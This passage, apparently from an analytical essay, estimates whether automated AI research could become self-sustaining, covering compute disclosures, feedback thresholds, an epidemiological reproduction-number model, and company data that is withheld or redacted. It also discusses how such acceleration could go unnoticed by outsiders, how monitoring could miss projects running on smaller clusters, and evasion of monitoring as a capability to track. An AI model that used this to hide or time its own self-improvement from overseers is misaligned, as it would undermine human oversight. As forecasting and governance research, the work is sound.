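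Faster software progress also affects r, which Forethought had lowered by 0.5 to allow for progress before 2030. If ASARA arrived in 2028 and software improved only as fast as Forethought assumed, r would be about 1.4 instead of 1.2. But if software improved tenfold in each of the four years before 2028, r would be about 1.0. So an early ASARA is not a clear reason to expect stronger acceleration.

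Progress looks much slower in small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, and better model designs and training methods made it a further 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 1.9 times as efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues found gains of about 1.5 times a year at small scale, compared with 2.5 times at the frontier.

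This matters because a software-only explosion would have to continue without larger training runs. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Automated researchers could then discover methods that would be useless until the company bought more chips. The appendix also gives an explanation for the historical pattern that would limit an explosion less. Developers expected compute to keep growing, so they had reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for different methods.

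Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this dependence on scale weakens the case for an explosion, but thinks the effect is small. He reasons that AI companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months. Compute grows little in that time, so most of the measured gain must come from the algorithms. His argument relies on a guess about how companies measure progress, and he asks them to publish the data.

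### Smaller training runs than expected

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He said that public estimates had usually been too high and that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the models used far fewer than 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

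Forethought's central case assumes that ASARA requires 10^28 operations. If 10^26 were enough, the midpoint of Forethought's range for the distance to the limits would fall from 11 orders of magnitude to 9. If the whole range moved by the same amount, it would fall from 6–16 orders of magnitude to 4–14.

The effect depends on how much AI progress the window covers. In the median case, three years of progress would take 7.7 months instead of 7.3. But the chance that the limits lie more than ten years of progress away would drop from 60% to 40%. If the chance of making ten years of progress in one year fell in proportion, it would drop from 18% to about 12%.

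Smaller training runs could also speed up the loop. A company with enough chips to perform 10^28 operations in three months could, in principle, perform 10^26 in under a day. A real run would take longer because some steps must happen in sequence. Even so, retraining would be less of an obstacle than if every new generation needed the whole data centre for months.

It would be hasty to assume 10^26 operations for ASARA. In the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the largest ones may have used more. All the models also fall well short of ASARA. The discussion also included the concern that if 10^26 operations are enough for a frontier model, an international agreement that monitors only the largest clusters could miss dangerous projects on smaller ones.

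AI research may need a lot of compute even if training runs are small. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and that experiments used the rest. Kaplan's disclosure therefore does not show whether a shortage of compute for experiments would hold back automated researchers.

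Forethought also assumed that software and compute had contributed equally to recent progress. Kaplan's remark suggests that software contributed more. If software's share were three-quarters and overall progress stayed at tenfold a year, software improving at its old pace would take 1.33 years instead of 2 to produce a year's worth of AI progress on its own. That would shorten the median window from about seven months to five. But a larger share means that software has been improving faster, so this adjustment overlaps with the higher estimates in the table and shouldn't be added to them.

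Kaplan's data also show how much developers can gain after the first stage of training. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article, gives these examples:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
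| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |

On Epoch's index, a tenfold increase in training compute has come with a gain of about 15 points. If the two indexes have similar scales, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about what a tenfold increase in training compute would bring, even though pretraining loss hardly changed. Some of that gain came from extra compute for reinforcement learning, so not all of it counts as software progress. Still, Forethought's adjustment for later improvements, which raised r by only 45%, may be too small.

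### Whether the loop can sustain itself

None of these measurements shows whether progress would keep accelerating if people and chips stopped adding to it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how strong the feedback would have to be, using a simple chain:

1. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 4.5 points. (This assumes that better algorithms help as much as the same increase in training compute.)
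2. If every point made research about 15% more productive, those 4.5 points would roughly double research effort.
3. In recent years, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have each grown about threefold a year, so a doubling of effort should bring one more doubling of efficiency.

Each doubling then leads to another of the same size. Above 15% per point, each gain leads to a larger one, so the acceleration sustains itself. Step 3 implies returns of about 1, close to the historical estimates of r, though it counts compute as well as labour.

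One point on the index is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The paper estimates the actual gain per point from a longer interval. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet appeared in February 2025, studies hadn't shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. Spread evenly, that is about 9% per point:

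4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

At 9%, each improvement in efficiency leads to a further one about 0.56 times as large. The feedback dies out once the total is a little over twice the original improvement, well short of self-sustaining acceleration.

The 9% could be too high, because staff probably overstate their gains and because labour is only one input to research. But it is an average over 16 points, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If nearly all of the benefit came in the last eight points, the gain over those eight was about 19% per point, above the threshold. According to the paper, the return is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

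The latest staff reports don't confirm a rise. Going from 4 times to 12 times as productive would meet the threshold of 15% per point only if the models had gained about seven points or fewer between the two reports. On Anthropic's own index, Claude Sonnet gained ten points in the eight months from version 3.5 to 3.7. At twice that pace, the models would have gained about 17 points in the seven months between the reports, and productivity would have risen only about 7% per point. All of these numbers are uncertain, and the two indexes may not match exactly.

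The threshold is just as uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold a year while research effort tripled, returns to research are twice as high and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so an actual gain of 9% would be enough. But the threshold goes back up if research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Two of the paper's nine authors, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

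Cotra takes METR's finding as a sign that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, though she calls this a naive extrapolation. A doubled pace is strong evidence that AI already helps a lot. But Anthropic was adding staff and chips throughout the period, so the doubling doesn't by itself show that the pace would keep rising without those additions.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

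METR measured progress on tasks with clear answers, which are also the tasks AI can most easily improve itself at. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* therefore distinguishes narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from the broad capabilities that matter in the wider economy. Self-improvement requires only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at optimising code and solving mathematical problems while improving slowly at work where success is hard to check, such as running a business.

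The window could then be much shorter for hacking, where success is often easy to check, than for dangers that depend on broad ability. But this division may not last, because a narrow system might discover a much better way for AI to learn from few examples, which would help in every area.

Even within AI development, the acceleration could stop early if AI improved only some of the necessary parts. Suppose that two processes each account for half of a training run's cost and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process became free, training would still cost half as much as before. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can at most double its efficiency. The paper calls the resulting bursts of progress "growth spurts". This limit applies mostly before full automation, since ASARA could work on every part of the process.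 It is still a reason not to extend a steep trend from 2026 directly to ASARA.

### A loop that amplifies before anyone notices

The pace of progress is also an unreliable guide to the strength of the loop. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, borrows an idea from epidemiology, where a disease spreads if each patient infects more than one other person on average. In Burtsev's model, the reproduction number of AI research is

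R = χ × a ÷ σ

where a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that benefit that survives testing, review and other delays in the research process, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle. If R is below 1, the effect fades.

The general level of research spending doesn't appear in the formula. A company can make rapid progress with R below 1 by hiring people and buying chips. It can also pass 1 with little visible change, because the amplification is weak at first and every gain has to wait for the next AI system before it helps. Suppose that R is 1.2 and a development cycle takes three months. However much research the company does, the extra progress from an initial gain can't double in less than about 11 months:

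3 × ln 2 ÷ ln 1.2 ≈ 11.4 months

During that time, the benchmark results might look like an ordinary good year.

R can also pass 1 while people still do part of the research, so self-amplifying progress could begin before ASARA. As in Forethought's model, it could then end as improvements got harder to find. A company whose staff check AI's work quickly might have a stronger loop than one with more autonomous agents whose work often fails, so Anthropic's 26% doesn't measure the strength of the loop.

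Measuring one company at a time could miss the threshold too. For example, suppose each gain at either of two identical companies led to a further gain 0.6 times as large at the same company and, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs, a gain 0.5 times as large at the other. Neither company's feedback loop could sustain itself alone, but together they would have a reproduction number of 1.1. The estimate of 9% per point excludes feedback between Anthropic and other companies, so it could understate the feedback across the industry.

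### The data that companies withhold

To estimate these quantities properly, researchers need figures that only the companies have. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists requests for such data, and the largest gap is in spending on AI labour. Nobody outside the companies knows how much compute they use to run AI researchers, or how that compares with spending on staff and experiments. Without those shares, outsiders cannot tell how fast research effort is growing, and r depends directly on that growth.

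The data also lack reliable training compute figures for most models released after 2024. Estimates of algorithmic progress need these figures because they compare a model's capability with the compute used to train it. Kaplan's disclosure gives an upper limit on training compute for most of one company's models in one year. Settling the dispute over methods that work only at large scale would also require companies to publish efficiency gains measured at several scales.

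Some of the missing evidence exists but is secret. Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI, and said the material could help its competitors. A company's public findings can also give a different impression from its private ones. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

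Outsiders also see the newest models late. Kaplan's charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic hadn't released by early December. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. If the window began with a system that a company used only internally, several months of the window could pass before anyone outside the company knew.

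The figures companies publish are hard to compare. Anthropic reports the share of its work that AI does with little supervision, while OpenAI has reported how fast its coding agents' share of research compute grew. Both companies have released their pretraining losses, but each uses its own code to calculate them, so only the trends are comparable. Kaplan has offered to share more data with OpenAI and other developers, and proposes tracking how much AI speeds up AI research, how capable it is overall, and how well it can evade monitoring.

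Companies could also run randomised experiments like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed, and could save money by using AI agents instead of human teams. It would be even cheaper to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.
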